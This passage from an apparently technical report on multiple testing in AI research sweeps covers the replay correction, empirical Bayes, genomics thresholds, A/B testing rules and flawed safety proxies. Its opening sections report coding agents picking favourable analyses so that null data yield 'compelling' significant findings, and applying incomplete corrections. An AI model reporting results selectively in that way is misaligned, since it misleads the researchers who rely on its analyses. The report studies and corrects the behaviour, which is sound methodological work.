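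Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, simulated 100 trials of a job-support programme that had no effect on any outcome, and asked agents for a "compelling, defensible finding". The agents could choose among nine outcomes, each measured at two dates, and could restrict the sample or add control variables. With a valid test chosen in advance, about 5% of findings would be significant at the 0.05 level. The actual rates were 54% for Claude Opus 5.5, 74% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 88% for GPT-6.1-Sol and 98% for GPT-6-Luna.

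The tests themselves were sound. When the researchers ran Luna's chosen analyses on new simulated data, only 4% to 6% of the results were significant. Almost all the false findings came from the choice of what to report.

### Replaying the agent

Unlike a human analyst, an agent can start again with no memory of its first attempt. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to estimate how much its choice depended on a favourable result:

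1. Draw many random subsamples of the data, each perhaps a tenth of the original size.
2. Run the agent's original analysis on each subsample. Call a subsample favourable if its p-value is at or below the original one, p.
3. Rerun the agent from the start, with the same prompt, on some favourable subsamples and some others.
4. Record how often it chooses the original analysis again. Let a₁ be that share among the favourable subsamples and a₀ the share among the others.

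If there is no real effect, a dataset is favourable with probability p. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a dataset is favourable, given that the agent chose this analysis, is

corrected p = p × a₁ / [p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀].

If the agent's choice doesn't depend on the result, a₁ equals a₀ and the p-value stays the same.

In one application, the researchers gave Luna the data from a well-known 1994 study of minimum wages and employment in fast-food restaurants, and asked for the most statistically compelling finding. Luna reported a rise in employment with a p-value of 0.0252. It chose the same analysis again in 12.6% of replays on favourable subsamples and 7.2% of the others, which gives

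0.0252 × 0.126 / (0.0252 × 0.126 + 0.9748 × 0.072) ≈ 0.043.

The upper confidence limit on the corrected value, which allows for the finite number of replays, was 0.052. The stricter rule requires that limit to be below 0.05, so the finding was no longer significant under that rule.

In the simulated trials with no effect, the correction reduced Luna's rate of significant findings from 98% to 5.1%. The researchers also removed any real treatment effect from the data of three published economics studies, and the rate there fell from 97% to 5.9%. When they added a real effect that a test chosen in advance would detect 79% of the time, the replay test detected it 50% of the time. For a larger effect, the detection rates were 99% for the test chosen in advance and 88% for the replay test.

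### Assumptions and cost

The replay correction assumes that the data are independent units and that nobody revised the prompt after seeing results. The original p-value must be valid for an analysis chosen in advance. The agent must describe its analysis accurately, since replays count as matches only if they test the same hypothesis with the same statistical model. Gunsilius and colleagues call this last assumption "trust your agent" and recommend that a stronger model check the matches if the agent is weak.

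The method also makes two assumptions that are harder to check. The agent's preference for favourable results must be similar on small subsamples and on the full data, and the agent must have a reasonable chance of choosing the same analysis again. In 19 of 99 simulated trials, the agent did not choose the original analysis in any replay, so the method gave no estimate.

Subsamples also come from the dataset that led the agent to its original choice, so they may share some of its quirks. The researchers prove a limit on the resulting distortion, but it is loose at practical sizes. If each subsample is a tenth of the data and the agent chooses the analysis 10% of the time, the limit allows its chance of choosing the analysis to be off by as much as 34 percentage points. Support for the method at these sizes therefore depends on the simulations.

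The main drawback is the number of replays, which was 240 or 640 per finding in the simulated trials and 3,000 in the minimum-wage application. That may be practical when each replay is a short data analysis, but a sweep takes much longer. In the August study, five agents working for 48 hours at $4 an hour each cost $960 per alignment failure. Repeating that 240 times would cost about $230,000 in model fees and require roughly 18,000 GPU-hours of training. An open-ended search would also rarely produce exactly the same method twice.

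Checking the winner of a sweep on new test items would take far fewer resources than replay. Replay is better suited to an agent that analyses a dataset the team can't easily extend, such as records of past incidents. As Gunsilius and colleagues use it, replay also corrects only the p-value. They note that it could in principle produce confidence intervals for the effect size, but this would take more computation.

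### Agents' own corrections

Agents often noticed that they had run many tests and corrected for them without being asked. This wasn't enough, because they corrected only for the tests they had run. A valid correction has to cover every analysis the agent might have reported if the data had looked different.

Sol's analysis of the minimum-wage data shows the difficulty of correcting a p-value by counting tests. Sol counted 26 tests and applied Holm's procedure, which raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. In replays, 25% to 36% of the analyses it chose were not among those 26, and the number of tests it counted ranged from 6 to 194. The correction therefore made the result non-significant without giving a valid guarantee, because the list left out analyses that Sol could have chosen. The replay correction gave a p-value of 0.053.

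Even with a complete list of analyses, Bonferroni would apply the same correction to each one. An analysis needs no correction if the agent would have chosen it whatever the result. One that the agent reports rarely, and only when the result is significant, may need a larger correction than Bonferroni provides.

The agents also used their corrections inconsistently. Luna corrected only 58% of its significant findings in the simulated trials. The other three agents corrected nearly all of theirs, but no agent used the corrected p-value for its headline result. In the minimum-wage application, Sonnet declined to lead with its strongest result, explaining that "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence". The replays showed no sign that this choice depended on significance. But Sonnet reported significant effects in 74% of the simulated trials, where no effects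 existed.

The agents' corrections also missed real effects. The researchers compared corrections on 49 simulated datasets that contained a real effect and for which Sol had reported the same analysis. Sol had corrected for 18 tests in 40 of these runs and made no correction in the other nine. Its results were significant in 30 datasets as reported, and in 39 with a conditional correction for its choice of analysis.

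## Shrinking estimates with empirical Bayes

Empirical Bayes methods adjust the measured gains themselves, which stricter thresholds and wider intervals leave unchanged. They use the scores of all the candidates to estimate how true gains are distributed across the sweep, then move each measured gain towards values that are plausible under that distribution. The distribution of true gains is the prior, and the updated distribution for one candidate, given its score, is the posterior. Empirical Bayes estimates the prior from the sweep, whereas a strict Bayesian chooses it before seeing the data.

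### The chance that one candidate is null

The simplest version is the two-groups model, which Efron (2008), in *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model*, applies to studies of thousands of genes. It assumes that each candidate is null with probability p₀ and real otherwise. Let z be a candidate's measured gain divided by its standard error, f₀(z) the density of z among null candidates, and f(z) its density among all candidates. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a candidate with score z is null is

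fdr(z) = p₀ × f₀(z) / f(z).

This is the local false discovery rate. In the running example p₀ is 0.95, and the scores of real candidates centre on about 2.8. A candidate at z = 3 has a measured gain of 4.2 points and a p-value of 0.00135, but its chance of being null is

0.95 × 0.0044 / (0.95 × 0.0044 + 0.05 × 0.393) ≈ 0.18.

About 6% of all candidates with z of 3 or more are null, but a team deciding about this one candidate needs its 18% probability of being null, which the team can use in the cost rule given earlier. The candidate is good enough to shortlist, but not to adopt as a safeguard if a false acceptance is 19 times as bad as a miss.

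Efron accepts cases with a local rate of 0.2 or less, and admits that this cut-off is subjective. In the example, using it would mean accepting about 45 real candidates and three null ones.

The team can estimate f(z) by counting. Efron's main example compares the activity of 6,033 genes in prostate cancer patients and healthy men. Seventeen genes scored between 3.1 and 3.3, where about 2.7 null genes would be expected, so roughly 16% of them were probably null. In practice, software fits a smooth curve to a histogram of all the scores, because counts in single bins are noisy. Efron estimated that about 7% of the genes, or 422, had real effects, but only 51 passed the 0.2 cut-off. A sweep can likewise provide good evidence that many candidates work without showing which ones.

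### Storey's estimate and q-values

The statistician John Storey found a simple way to estimate p₀. The p-values of null candidates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while those of real candidates cluster near 0. Nearly all large p-values therefore come from null candidates. *Estimating the Proportion of True Null Hypotheses for Multiple Comparisons* gives the formula as

p₀ ≈ (number of p-values above λ) / [(1 − λ) × m],

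where m is the number of tests and λ is a cut-off that the team chooses. With λ at 0.5, the running example would have about 950 p-values above the cut-off, and 950 / 1,000 gives the correct 95%. But the estimate has a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points even if the tests are independent, so the estimated base rate could easily be 2% or 8%. Lowering λ to 0.2 halves this uncertainty and adds very little bias here. It would add more if the real effects were weak.

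Harmful candidates inflate the estimated null share when the tests are one-sided, because their p-values cluster near 1. If 600 of the 1,900 candidates that don't work raised the failure rate by 4 points, the formula would give an impossible 125%. In simulations, *Control procedures and estimators of the false discovery rate* found that the estimates varied widely when there were few tests, and were too high on average when effects were weak.

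Multiplying a BH-adjusted p-value by the estimated null share gives a q-value, which estimates the FDR among all candidates that score at least as well. This barely helps when 95% of candidates are null, but it would halve every adjusted p-value if half of the candidates worked.

### Tweedie's formula

The two-groups model also corrects the estimated size of a gain. The candidate at z = 3 has an 82% chance of a 4-point gain and an 18% chance of none, so its expected gain is 3.3 points instead of the measured 4.2.

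This calculation used the true prior. Tweedie's formula gives the same answer without it, as long as the errors are normal with a known standard error:

expected true effect = z + slope of log f(z),

with effects measured in standard errors. If the histogram of scores is falling at z, more candidates have true effects below z than above it, so a candidate found there probably had good luck. At z = 3 in the example, the slope is −0.67. The estimate is therefore 2.33 standard errors, which is again 3.3 points. In the prostate data, *Two Modeling Strategies for Empirical Bayes Estimation* (2014) reports that the formula shrinks the highest score from 5.29 to 4.09.

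The formula is least reliable for the winner, because only about five candidates in the example would score above 4.5 standard errors, too few to estimate a slope well. *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) adds that a smoothed histogram may not correspond to any possible prior, in which case the result isn't a true posterior mean. The paper says this matters most in the tails. Its alternative is the horseshoe prior, which shrinks small effects strongly and leaves large ones almost unchanged.

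### Normal and adaptive shrinkage

An older approach, James–Stein estimation, amounts to assuming that true gains follow a normal distribution. If τ² is the variance of the true gains and s is the standard error, then

estimated gain = average gain + [τ² / (τ² + s²)] × (measured gain − average gain).

In the example, the measured gains have a variance of about 2.76 squared points. Sampling noise accounts for 2.00 of this, which leaves 0.76 for τ². Each estimate therefore keeps 28% of its distance from the average gain of 0.2 points. This cuts the average squared error across all 2,000 candidates by about 72%, but mainly by improving the estimates for null candidates. The estimate for the candidate measured at 4.2 points shrinks to 1.3, and the estimate for a winner measured at 7.5 points shrinks to 2.2, below its true gain of 4.

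Adaptive shrinkage, introduced in *False discovery rates* (Stephens, 2016), assumes only that the distribution of true effects has a single peak, at zero. The software fits this distribution as a mixture of a spike at zero and many normal distributions of different widths. It also uses each candidate's standard error. In one simulation, half the measurements were ten times as noisy as the rest. Including the noisy half made standard FDR methods less confident about the precise measurements but had no effect on adaptive shrinkage.

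Stephens recommends judging candidates by the local false sign rate, the probability of being wrong about whether an effect is positive or negative. If a candidate has a 95% chance of helping, a 3% chance of doing nothing and a 2% chance of harming, its local false discovery rate is 3% and its local false sign rate is 5%. The local false sign rate counts a zero effect as an error, unlike the wrong-sign rate defined earlier. Its advantage is that it depends less on p₀, which no dataset can determine precisely because an effect of zero looks the same as a minuscule one.

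The single-peak assumption is wrong for the running example, where gains are either 0 or 4 points, but it is more realistic for most sweeps. In Stephens's simulations, nominal 95% bounds were usually right 92% to 96% of the time. That rate fell to about 85% for significant discoveries when the true effects were skewed and the fitted prior was symmetric. Skewed effects are likely in a sweep if harmful changes are larger or more common than helpful ones.

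### Grouping candidates by method family

A hierarchical, or multilevel, model gives each method family its own average gain and assumes that these averages come from a shared distribution. The model pulls each candidate's estimated gain towards its family's average, and pulls the average of a small family towards that of the whole sweep.

*Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2009) illustrates this kind of pooling with a study of exam coaching in eight schools. The largest measured effect was a gain of 28 points, with a standard error of 15. The model shrank this estimate to 11 and raised the lowest from −3 to 6.

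Suppose one family in the running example has 100 candidates, of which 30 are real, and the other 1,900 candidates include the remaining 70 real ones. A candidate at z = 3 from that family would have a 3% chance of being null and an estimated gain of 3.9 points. A candidate with the same z from outside the family would have a 23% chance of being null and an estimated gain of 3.1 points. *Beyond Tweedie's Formula* (2026) extends Tweedie's formula to use such information about each case, so a team could use a candidate's family, agent or search round.

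### Heavy tails

The shape of the prior strongly affects how much each estimate should shrink. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) describes a prior based on experiments at the search engine Bing, where most changes did almost nothing and a few had very large effects. Under this heavy-tailed prior, the best estimate shrinks modest gains almost to zero, since they are probably luck, but leaves outliers nearly unchanged. A normal prior with the same variance would shrink every result by about 60%.

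The shape of the distribution of true effects also affects which changes to launch. If launching has no drawbacks, Azevedo and colleagues calculate that Bing should launch anything with a z-score above 0.47 (a p-value below 32%). Drawbacks equivalent to a 0.01% loss in the metric raise the threshold to 2.39, but drawbacks five times as large raise it only to 3.61, because results that extreme are usually real. For a safety team, the drawbacks could be extra compute or added complexity.

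Heavy tails favour testing many candidates briefly. In *A/B Testing*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018) ask whether most of the benefit comes from typical ideas or from rare, large successes that a small test can detect. As summarised in *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024), they conclude that a company should split its users equally across all its ideas if the tails are heavy enough, and put them all into one test if the tails are light and users are scarce.

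Suppose one candidate in 2,000 fixes 20% of the test items and breaks none. A sweep of 2,000 candidates on 1,000 items each would contain one such candidate on average. With the same 2 million evaluations, the team could test 20,000 candidates on 100 items each. That sweep would contain about ten of these candidates, and about six would pass a Bonferroni-corrected sign test. But the larger sweep would find almost none of the 4-point gains.

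This comparison assumes that the extra candidates are as good as the first 2,000, and it ignores the resources needed to produce them. Training them would take 9,000 more GPU-hours, at half a GPU-hour each. There is some evidence that gains in AI research have heavy tails. For example, a single change produced about 80% of the total gain in Safdar and Saadeldin's project. But there is no good estimate of how heavy the tails are for safety interventions.

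### Does selection matter to a Bayesian?

Many Bayesians argue that choosing the winner requires no correction. García Rasines's lecture notes in *Selective Inference* quote the statistician A. P. Dawid, who held that a posterior is the same whether the quantity was "chosen in advance or selected in the light of the data". The posterior already conditions on all the data, so the reason for looking at a particular candidate doesn't change it.

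In the running example, using the right prior shrinks the winner's measured gain of 7.5 points to its true gain of 4.0, even though the calculation doesn't take into account that the winner was the best of 2,000.

Gelman and colleagues argue that multilevel models usually remove the need for corrections because they move estimates closer together instead of widening the intervals. They simulated the eight schools with small true differences and compared every pair. Without a correction, 7% of comparisons were significant, and only 63% of those had the right sign. With the multilevel model, 0.5% were significant, and 89% of those had the right sign. However, the simulated effects came from a normal distribution, as the model assumed. Gelman and colleagues accept that FDR methods make sense in genetics, where many effects may be truly zero. A sweep full of changes that do nothing is more similar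 to a genetics study than to an education study like the eight schools.

The main reply is that the Bayesian result depends on the prior. García Rasines points out that a flat prior, which treats all effect sizes as equally likely, gives nearly the same answers as ignoring selection, so it can't be a neutral choice. The table shows how several priors would affect the running example.

| Assumed prior | Chance that a candidate measured at 4.2 points is null | Its estimated gain | Estimated gain of a winner measured at 7.5 points |
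| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% of candidates gain 4 points (correct) | 18% | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| 50% gain 4 points | 1% | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 5% gain 8 points | 88% | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| Normal, with the correct mean and variance | 0% by assumption | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Normal, centred on zero, standard deviation 4 points | 0% by assumption | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| Flat | 0% by assumption | 4.2 | 7.5 |

A wrong effect size mainly distorts the estimate for the winner, while a wrong base rate mainly distorts the list of accepted candidates. For example, a team that believed half its candidates worked, and accepted those it calculated had at most a 20% chance of being null, would accept about 82 real candidates and 54 null ones. It would expect 3% of the list to be null, but the true share would be 40%.

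The results for the normal prior with the correct mean and variance partly support Gelman and colleagues. If the team accepted candidates with at least a 95% posterior chance of a positive gain, the cut-off would be about 3.9 points, the same as for BH at 10%. The model would have corrected for multiple testing without a separate adjustment, even though its prior had the wrong shape. But about 9% of the accepted candidates would be null, and the estimated gains would be far too low.

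Estimating the prior from the sweep exposes the worst mistakes in assumptions about it. If half the candidates worked, about 930 would pass an uncorrected test at 0.05, but only about 183 do. The normal prior predicts that fewer than one candidate will score above 6 points, but about eight do. A team should compare predicted and observed counts in this way before trusting any posterior.

Polson and colleagues object that empirical Bayes uses the data twice, first to choose the prior and then to update it. It then treats the estimated prior as if it were known, so its intervals are too narrow. They recommend a full hierarchical model, which also puts a prior on the unknown features of the prior. They accept that the two approaches nearly agree when there are thousands of similar cases, so the objection matters less for a sweep of 2,000 than for a smaller one, such as the August study's 44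 methods for reward hacking.

### What goes wrong in agent searches

All these methods treat candidates as exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the scores, the team has no reason to expect one to do better than another. Searches by agents break this assumption because agents learn from earlier results. Suppose 1% of the first 1,000 candidates work and 9% of the last 1,000 do. The average is still 5%, so the pooled model gives every candidate at z = 3 an 18% chance of being null. The true chance is 53% for an early candidate and 10% for a late one. Including the search round in the model would fix this.

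A correct prior would not fix adaptive reuse. In the earlier example, an agent built a model by combining ten lucky changes, and the model had a measured gain of 7.6 points but a true gain of zero. Even with the correct prior for the running example, the two-groups model would give the agent's model a 0.03% chance of being null, because the formula wrongly assumes that the error in that model's measured gain centres on zero. Dawid's argument doesn't apply here, because it requires a correct model of the data as well as a correct prior.

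Near-duplicates can make a lucky result look like a discovery. In the running example, about 9.5 candidates score between 2.9 and 3.1 standard errors, and about 1.7 of them are null. Suppose the agents add 50 near-copies of a useless method that happened to score 3. That range then holds about 60 candidates, and the estimated local rate falls from 18% to 3%, although 87% of them are null. The team should keep one candidate from each group of near-copies, or model the luck they share.

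Correlated noise changes the distribution of null scores. Efron simulated 3,000 correlated tests and applied BH at 10%. The false discovery proportion averaged 9% overall. It averaged 29% in the 5% of simulations with the most spread-out scores, and 3% in the 5% with the least spread-out scores.

Efron's remedy is an empirical null, in which the team estimates the mean and standard deviation of the null scores from the central peak of the histogram instead of assuming they are 0 and 1. This reduced the number of discoveries from 107 to none in a breast cancer dataset and raised it from 22 to 180 in an HIV dataset. However, estimating the null makes the local false discovery rate two to three times less precise near the usual cut-off.

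An empirical null would help with the unlucky baseline described earlier, which scored 2 points too low. It would be centred on 2 points, and BH at 10% would then accept about 92 real candidates and 10 null ones, instead of 100 real and about 450 null. But if most candidates truly gained 2 points, the empirical null would subtract a real improvement, so the team should rerun the baseline before using it.

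## Rules used in genome studies and online experiments

Geneticists and technology companies tested hypotheses in bulk long before AI agents did. Both produced many false findings at first and then changed their rules, so their experience is a guide to which rules work at scale and what they depend on.

### The failure of candidate genes

Early studies of genes and disease usually tested a candidate gene, meaning one with a plausible role in the disease. Researchers checked whether patients carried a particular version of the gene more often than healthy people. By 2013, according to *The Genetics of Major Depression*, a search for genetic associations with depression returned more than 1,500 articles. Researchers had tested almost 200 genes, but few groups agreed with each other.

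If none of those 200 genes had any effect, testing each one once at the 0.05 level would still produce about ten significant results. A group that tested two or three genes had no obvious reason to correct for the others. The samples were also too small. One pooled analysis of a variant in the serotonin transporter gene had 941 patients and 2,110 controls, which gave it about 12% power.

In *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses*, Border and colleagues (2019) retested the 18 genes that researchers had studied at least ten times in connection with depression, using samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. The earlier findings did not hold up, and Border and colleagues concluded that most of the reported associations were probably false positives. Depression is still heritable, but Matthew Keller, the senior researcher, explained in CU Boulder's *Do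 depression genes exist?* (2019) that very many variants influence it, each with a tiny effect, whereas the small earlier studies had looked for large effects.

### Where 5 × 10⁻⁸ comes from

A genome-wide association study tests common variants across the whole genome, often millions of them. Dividing 0.05 by the number of variants would be too strict, because people tend to inherit neighbouring variants together. This pattern, called linkage disequilibrium, makes the test results for neighbours nearly the same, like those of near-duplicate methods in a sweep. Geneticists therefore correct for the effective number of independent tests.

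*The Framingham Heart Study 100K SNP genome-wide association study resource* sets out the arithmetic. In people of European descent, testing every common variant in a stretch of 500,000 DNA letters is equivalent to about 150 independent tests. The genome has about 3 billion letters, or 6,000 such stretches, which makes 900,000 tests. Rounding up to a million gives

0.05 / 1,000,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁸.

In *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans* (2008), Dudbridge and Gusnanto checked the genome-wide significance threshold by permuting real British data and got 7.2 × 10⁻⁸, equivalent to correcting for about 700,000 tests.

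The threshold is set for the whole genome rather than for each study. A laboratory that tests only 300,000 variants normally uses the same threshold as one that tests ten million, so counting fewer tests does not give it a looser one. *Genome-Wide Association Studies of Hypertension* credits the geneticists Risch and Merikangas with proposing the threshold.

In 2007 the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium, a British research group, arrived at a similar figure without counting tests. As *Rejection odds and rejection ratios* explains, the group put the odds that a given variant was truly associated with a disease at 1 to 100,000, assumed 50% power, and wanted ten true findings for every false one. The cut-off is then

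(1/100,000 × 0.5) / 10 = 5 × 10⁻⁷.

Later studies replicated nearly all of the 21 associations the group reported. In the running example, the odds are 1 to 19, and the same formula gives a cut-off of about 0.0026, close to the 0.003 from BH at 10%.

### Larger samples and a disputed threshold

Meeting a threshold this strict takes more participants than most groups can recruit, so groups pool their results. Studies of height, obesity and schizophrenia have used more than 100,000 people. Geneticists also came to expect confirmation in a separate sample before anyone builds on an association. Pooling doesn't provide that confirmation if the larger study includes the original participants, because a chance association in their data also affects the pooled result.

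As samples grew, some researchers asked whether the threshold had become too strict. *Revisiting the genome-wide significance threshold for common variant GWAS* (Chen, Boehnke and colleagues, 2021) checked the results of an early study of height in 133,653 people against a later study of nearly 700,000.

| Rule | Regions confirmed by the later study | Regions not confirmed | True regions in simulations | False regions in simulations |
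| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p below 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 157 | 0 | 181 | 1.6 |
| p below 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 217 | 1 | 223 | 4.9 |
| BH at 5%, one test per region | 351 | 2 | 301 | 22 |

The comparison with the later study makes the looser rules look better than they are, because that study included everyone in the earlier one. In the simulations, which are a fairer test, 6.8% of BH's findings were false, slightly above its limit. Relaxing the threshold is also riskier in small samples. In simulations with about 20,000 people, 77% to 87% of the extra regions found at 5 × 10⁻⁷ for three blood-fat measures were real, compared with 90% or more in the large studies of height and body mass.

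Chen, Boehnke and colleagues recommend the strict threshold when each follow-up is expensive, such as building an animal model, and a looser one when a few false leads do little harm. Deploying a safeguard differs from drawing up a shortlist in the same way.

Rare variants require a stricter threshold. They have little correlation with common variants, so the number of independent tests for both kinds together is nearly the sum of their separate counts, as *Estimating Genome-Wide Significance for Whole-Genome Sequencing Studies* found. *Genealogy-based trait association with LOCATER boosts power at loci with allelic heterogeneity* calls a threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸ "overly generous" for its data. The researchers simulated 1,000 random traits with no genetic cause, ran the whole analysis on each, and recorded the smallest p-value from each run. The resulting threshold was 7.17 × 10⁻⁹, equivalent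 to correcting for about seven million tests.

Other groups calculate a more lenient threshold for their own data. *Genetic Determinants of Telomere Length in African American Youth* reduced 7.5 million variants to 431,896 independent tests and used a threshold of 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. That may well be a better estimate for one study, but groups that each count their own tests lose part of the benefit of a common rule.

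### How companies run online experiments

Companies that run A/B tests have no equivalent of the genome-wide threshold and rely more on deciding in advance what counts as success. Microsoft's search engine Bing uses an "overall evaluation criterion", which *Introduction and Motivation* describes as weighing revenue against measures of user experience, such as how often people come back. If revenue were the only measure, filling the page with advertisements would count as a success.

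Guardrail metrics are measures that must stay within limits whatever happens to the main metric. Some protect users, and others check that the experiment worked. The most useful check compares the sizes of the two groups. In *Power Analysis is Essential*, Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026) describe a published comparison of advertisements that should have split views evenly but had 65,495 on one side and 83,331 on the other. Chance would produce a split this uneven about once in 10⁴⁶⁰ attempts, so something other than chance affected which group people were assigned to.

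A sweep needs a similar check. If a candidate has scores for only 940 of the 1,000 items because some runs timed out, the missing 60 could hide a 6-point difference.

Companies also watch experiments while they run, which used to cause problems. In 2014 the testing platform Optimizely let customers check results and stop experiments at any time. Its dashboard showed one minus the p-value under the label "Chance to beat the baseline", which is the misreading of p-values that Greenland and colleagues list first.

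Berman, Pekelis and colleagues (2018), in *p-Hacking and False Discovery in A/B Testing*, studied 2,101 of these experiments day by day. They checked whether experimenters suddenly became more likely to stop when a result crossed a significance threshold. They estimate that 57% of experimenters whose results came near 90% confidence stopped because of it, and that this raised the false discovery rate in that group from 33% to 42%. However, they measured clicks anywhere on the page, the platform's default goal, and couldn't tell whether that was the goal each customer cared about.

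*An Investigation of p-Hacking in E-Commerce A/B Testing* found essentially no evidence of p-hacking in the designated target metrics of 2,270 experiments that 242 firms ran on another platform.

Berman and Van den Bulte later estimated false discoveries for a larger set of effects from Optimizely, which also dates from 2014 according to MarketerHire's *A/B Testing Tips From Wharton*. *False Discovery in A/B Testing* estimates that 28% to 37% of results significant at the 10% level were false, compared with the 18% to 25% reported earlier for the 5% level. It attributes these rates mostly to the 70% of effects that were truly zero, and less to low power. The base-rate formula partly supports this, since with 70% null effects, about 10% of results significant at the 5% level would be false even with perfect power. The paper recommends two-stage designs with several variations instead of simple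 A/B tests.

In 2015, Optimizely introduced sequential tests, which remain valid however often customers check the results. It also applies a tiered version of the Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure across the metrics and variations in an experiment, with the tiers arranged so that extra metrics don't delay results for the primary one. This correction covers only a single experiment, so a company that runs a thousand experiments still has many chances of a false discovery.

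Spotify's *Are Optimal Multiple Testing Corrections Optimal for You?* favors Bonferroni over BH because it lets experimenters run a separate sequential test on each metric without waiting for results on the others. It also points out that planning a sample size for BH requires first guessing how many metrics will show a real effect.

### Reruns and holdbacks

Kohavi and colleagues recommend replicating any surprising result, following Twyman's law that a figure that looks interesting is usually wrong. For example, a published test with 919 visits had reported that rounding the corners of buttons raised clicks by 55%, with a p-value of 0.037. *Power Analysis is Essential* describes three replications by experimenters who had seen thousands of experiments, in which gains rarely exceeded 2% or 3%. They chose the metric and the length of each test in advance and ran the tests on three websites,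 each with about two million users or more. The gains were 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, and none was significant.

Borderline results are worth rerunning too. Airbnb's search team set its significance level at 0.01 and repeated any experiment with a p-value between 0.01 and 0.10, according to Kohavi's comment on the online copy of the earlier paper. Suppose the team in the running example did the same with its one-sided tests, and required each rerun to reach 0.01 on 1,000 new items. It would accept 69 real candidates and 19 null ones immediately, and rerun about 196 others. The reruns would add 17 real candidates and about two null ones, and would require only 10% more evaluations.

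About 19% of the final list would be false acceptances, compared with 52% for the uncorrected test, and the list would include almost as many real improvements. Most of the remaining false acceptances are candidates that passed the first time and were not retested. For a sweep, it would be better to also retest all candidates that pass the first time.

After a company launches an accepted change, it can keep a small share of users, called a holdback group, on the old version to check the change over a longer period. Berman and colleagues mention that Optimizely's customers could do this to monitor a control group continuously. A company can also use a holdback to detect effects that fade and to check many small changes together.

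A team running a sweep could keep its original baseline and run it beside the current system on every new set of items. If the team has accepted 20 changes that supposedly gain 0.3 points each, the current system should score 6 points higher than the baseline. With 1,000 items and the two systems disagreeing on 20% of them, that difference is about four standard errors, while a single 0.3-point gain would be too small to detect.

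### How agent sweeps compare

| | Genome studies | Online experiments | Agent sweeps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of new data | High: more people to recruit and genotype | Moderate: weeks of user traffic | Low for generated items, high for rare failures |
| Stability | Inherited variants don't change | Websites and users change | Saved checkpoints don't change, but training runs vary and base models are soon replaced |
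| Hypotheses fixed in advance | Yes, as a list of variants | Yes within a test, though one test often inspires the next | Rarely, because agents build on earlier scores |
| Shared registry | Consortia publish results for millions of variants | Partial, because much of the data is confidential | Usually only the team's own log |

New data should be easier to get for a sweep than for a genome study or an online experiment. The button experiments ran for six to 16 weeks each, while a model can answer thousands of new items in hours. The main exception is a failure so rare that a team struggles to write items that trigger it.

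Sweep claims about a saved checkpoint are also more stable than claims from online experiments. Anyone with the model's weights and the test items can rerun the evaluation years later, whereas nobody could repeat the original button test exactly, because the website had closed. A claim about a training recipe is harder to check and may be out of date once the team changes its base model.

Sweeps lag furthest behind genetics in their use of registries. The height and blood-fat consortia publish results for the variants that failed as well as those that passed, so Chen, Boehnke and colleagues could test other thresholds years later. Online experiments fall between sweeps and genetics. GoodUI, a public collection, documents more than 600 tests, and Kohavi, Linowski and Vermeer (2025) placed their plan for repeating popular design patterns in a public trial registry. But these researchers can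 share only results that the companies approve, so the public record may still be selective.

### What transfers to agents

Automated sweeps can also log every test, and this is easier with agents because the scoring software can record each test automatically. Publishing the logs would also let teams account for each other's tests. If 50 teams search the same benchmark and each corrects only for its own candidates, they are in much the same position as the candidate-gene researchers.

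A common threshold would help with that, but its value can't come from genetics. At the genetics threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸, a candidate in the running example would need a measured gain of about 7.5 points, and the team would find fewer than one of the 100 real improvements on average. Geneticists can count their tests because the genome is finite, whereas agents can always propose another candidate. A community could still agree on a maximum number of candidates per benchmark. If the maximum were 100,000, the threshold would be 5 × 10⁻⁷, and detecting a 4-point gain with 80% power would take about 4,100 items.

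Even a very strict threshold doesn't protect against adaptive reuse. The worthless model that an agent assembled from ten lucky changes scored about 5.4 standard errors above the baseline, roughly enough to pass the genome-wide threshold. Geneticists avoid this problem because they don't rewrite the list of variants after seeing which ones scored well.

For the same reason, a team can't easily copy the geneticists' method of simulating random traits. The geneticists could run a fixed analysis 1,000 times, but an agent would propose different candidates each time. The team would have to repeat the whole search 1,000 times, which would take even more compute than the replay correction.

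Like agents, online experimenters choose their next idea after seeing the last result. They can do this safely because each experiment measures new user behaviour, so luck in one test doesn't carry over directly into the next. It can carry over when an agent rescores every idea on the same 1,000 items. Lindon recommends online FDR control for agents in a setting where every trial collects new data from devices. A sweep that applies this correction but reuses the same data follows only part of the practice.

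Independent replication is therefore the most valuable rule to borrow. The minimum is a confirmation stage on new items. For a recipe, a second team should also do the retraining, preferably from a written description, because rerunning the same code could reproduce the same bug.

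## Why these methods cannot correct a flawed safety metric

The corrections, confirmation stages and shrinkage methods described so far concern a candidate's true effect on the metric. That metric, such as the share of harmful prompts that a model refuses, is only a proxy for the safety property that the team wants. If a candidate raises the metric without improving that property, the team would be wrong to conclude that the model is safer, even after correctly rejecting the null hypothesis.

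New test data don't correct a flawed safety metric. Biau (2026) proves in *The Random Analyst* that testing a selected analysis on an independent sample removes the error that selection caused. But the proof assumes that every candidate analysis, if chosen in advance, would approach the true value as the sample grew. A candidate that exploits a flaw in a benchmark breaks this assumption, and its gain will reappear on every new sample of items built the same way.

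Even a proxy that correlates strongly with its target can give biased estimates and unreliable confidence intervals, according to *proxymate* (2026), which presents a software package for checking proxies. Safety benchmarks have an extra step where errors can enter. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) calls them a "proxy-of-a-proxy" because designers first reduce an abstract idea of safety to a set of prompts and then reduce the model's responses to a number. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks, and found problems in the choice of tasks and scoring that undermine claims based on the results.

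### The false discovery rate for the target

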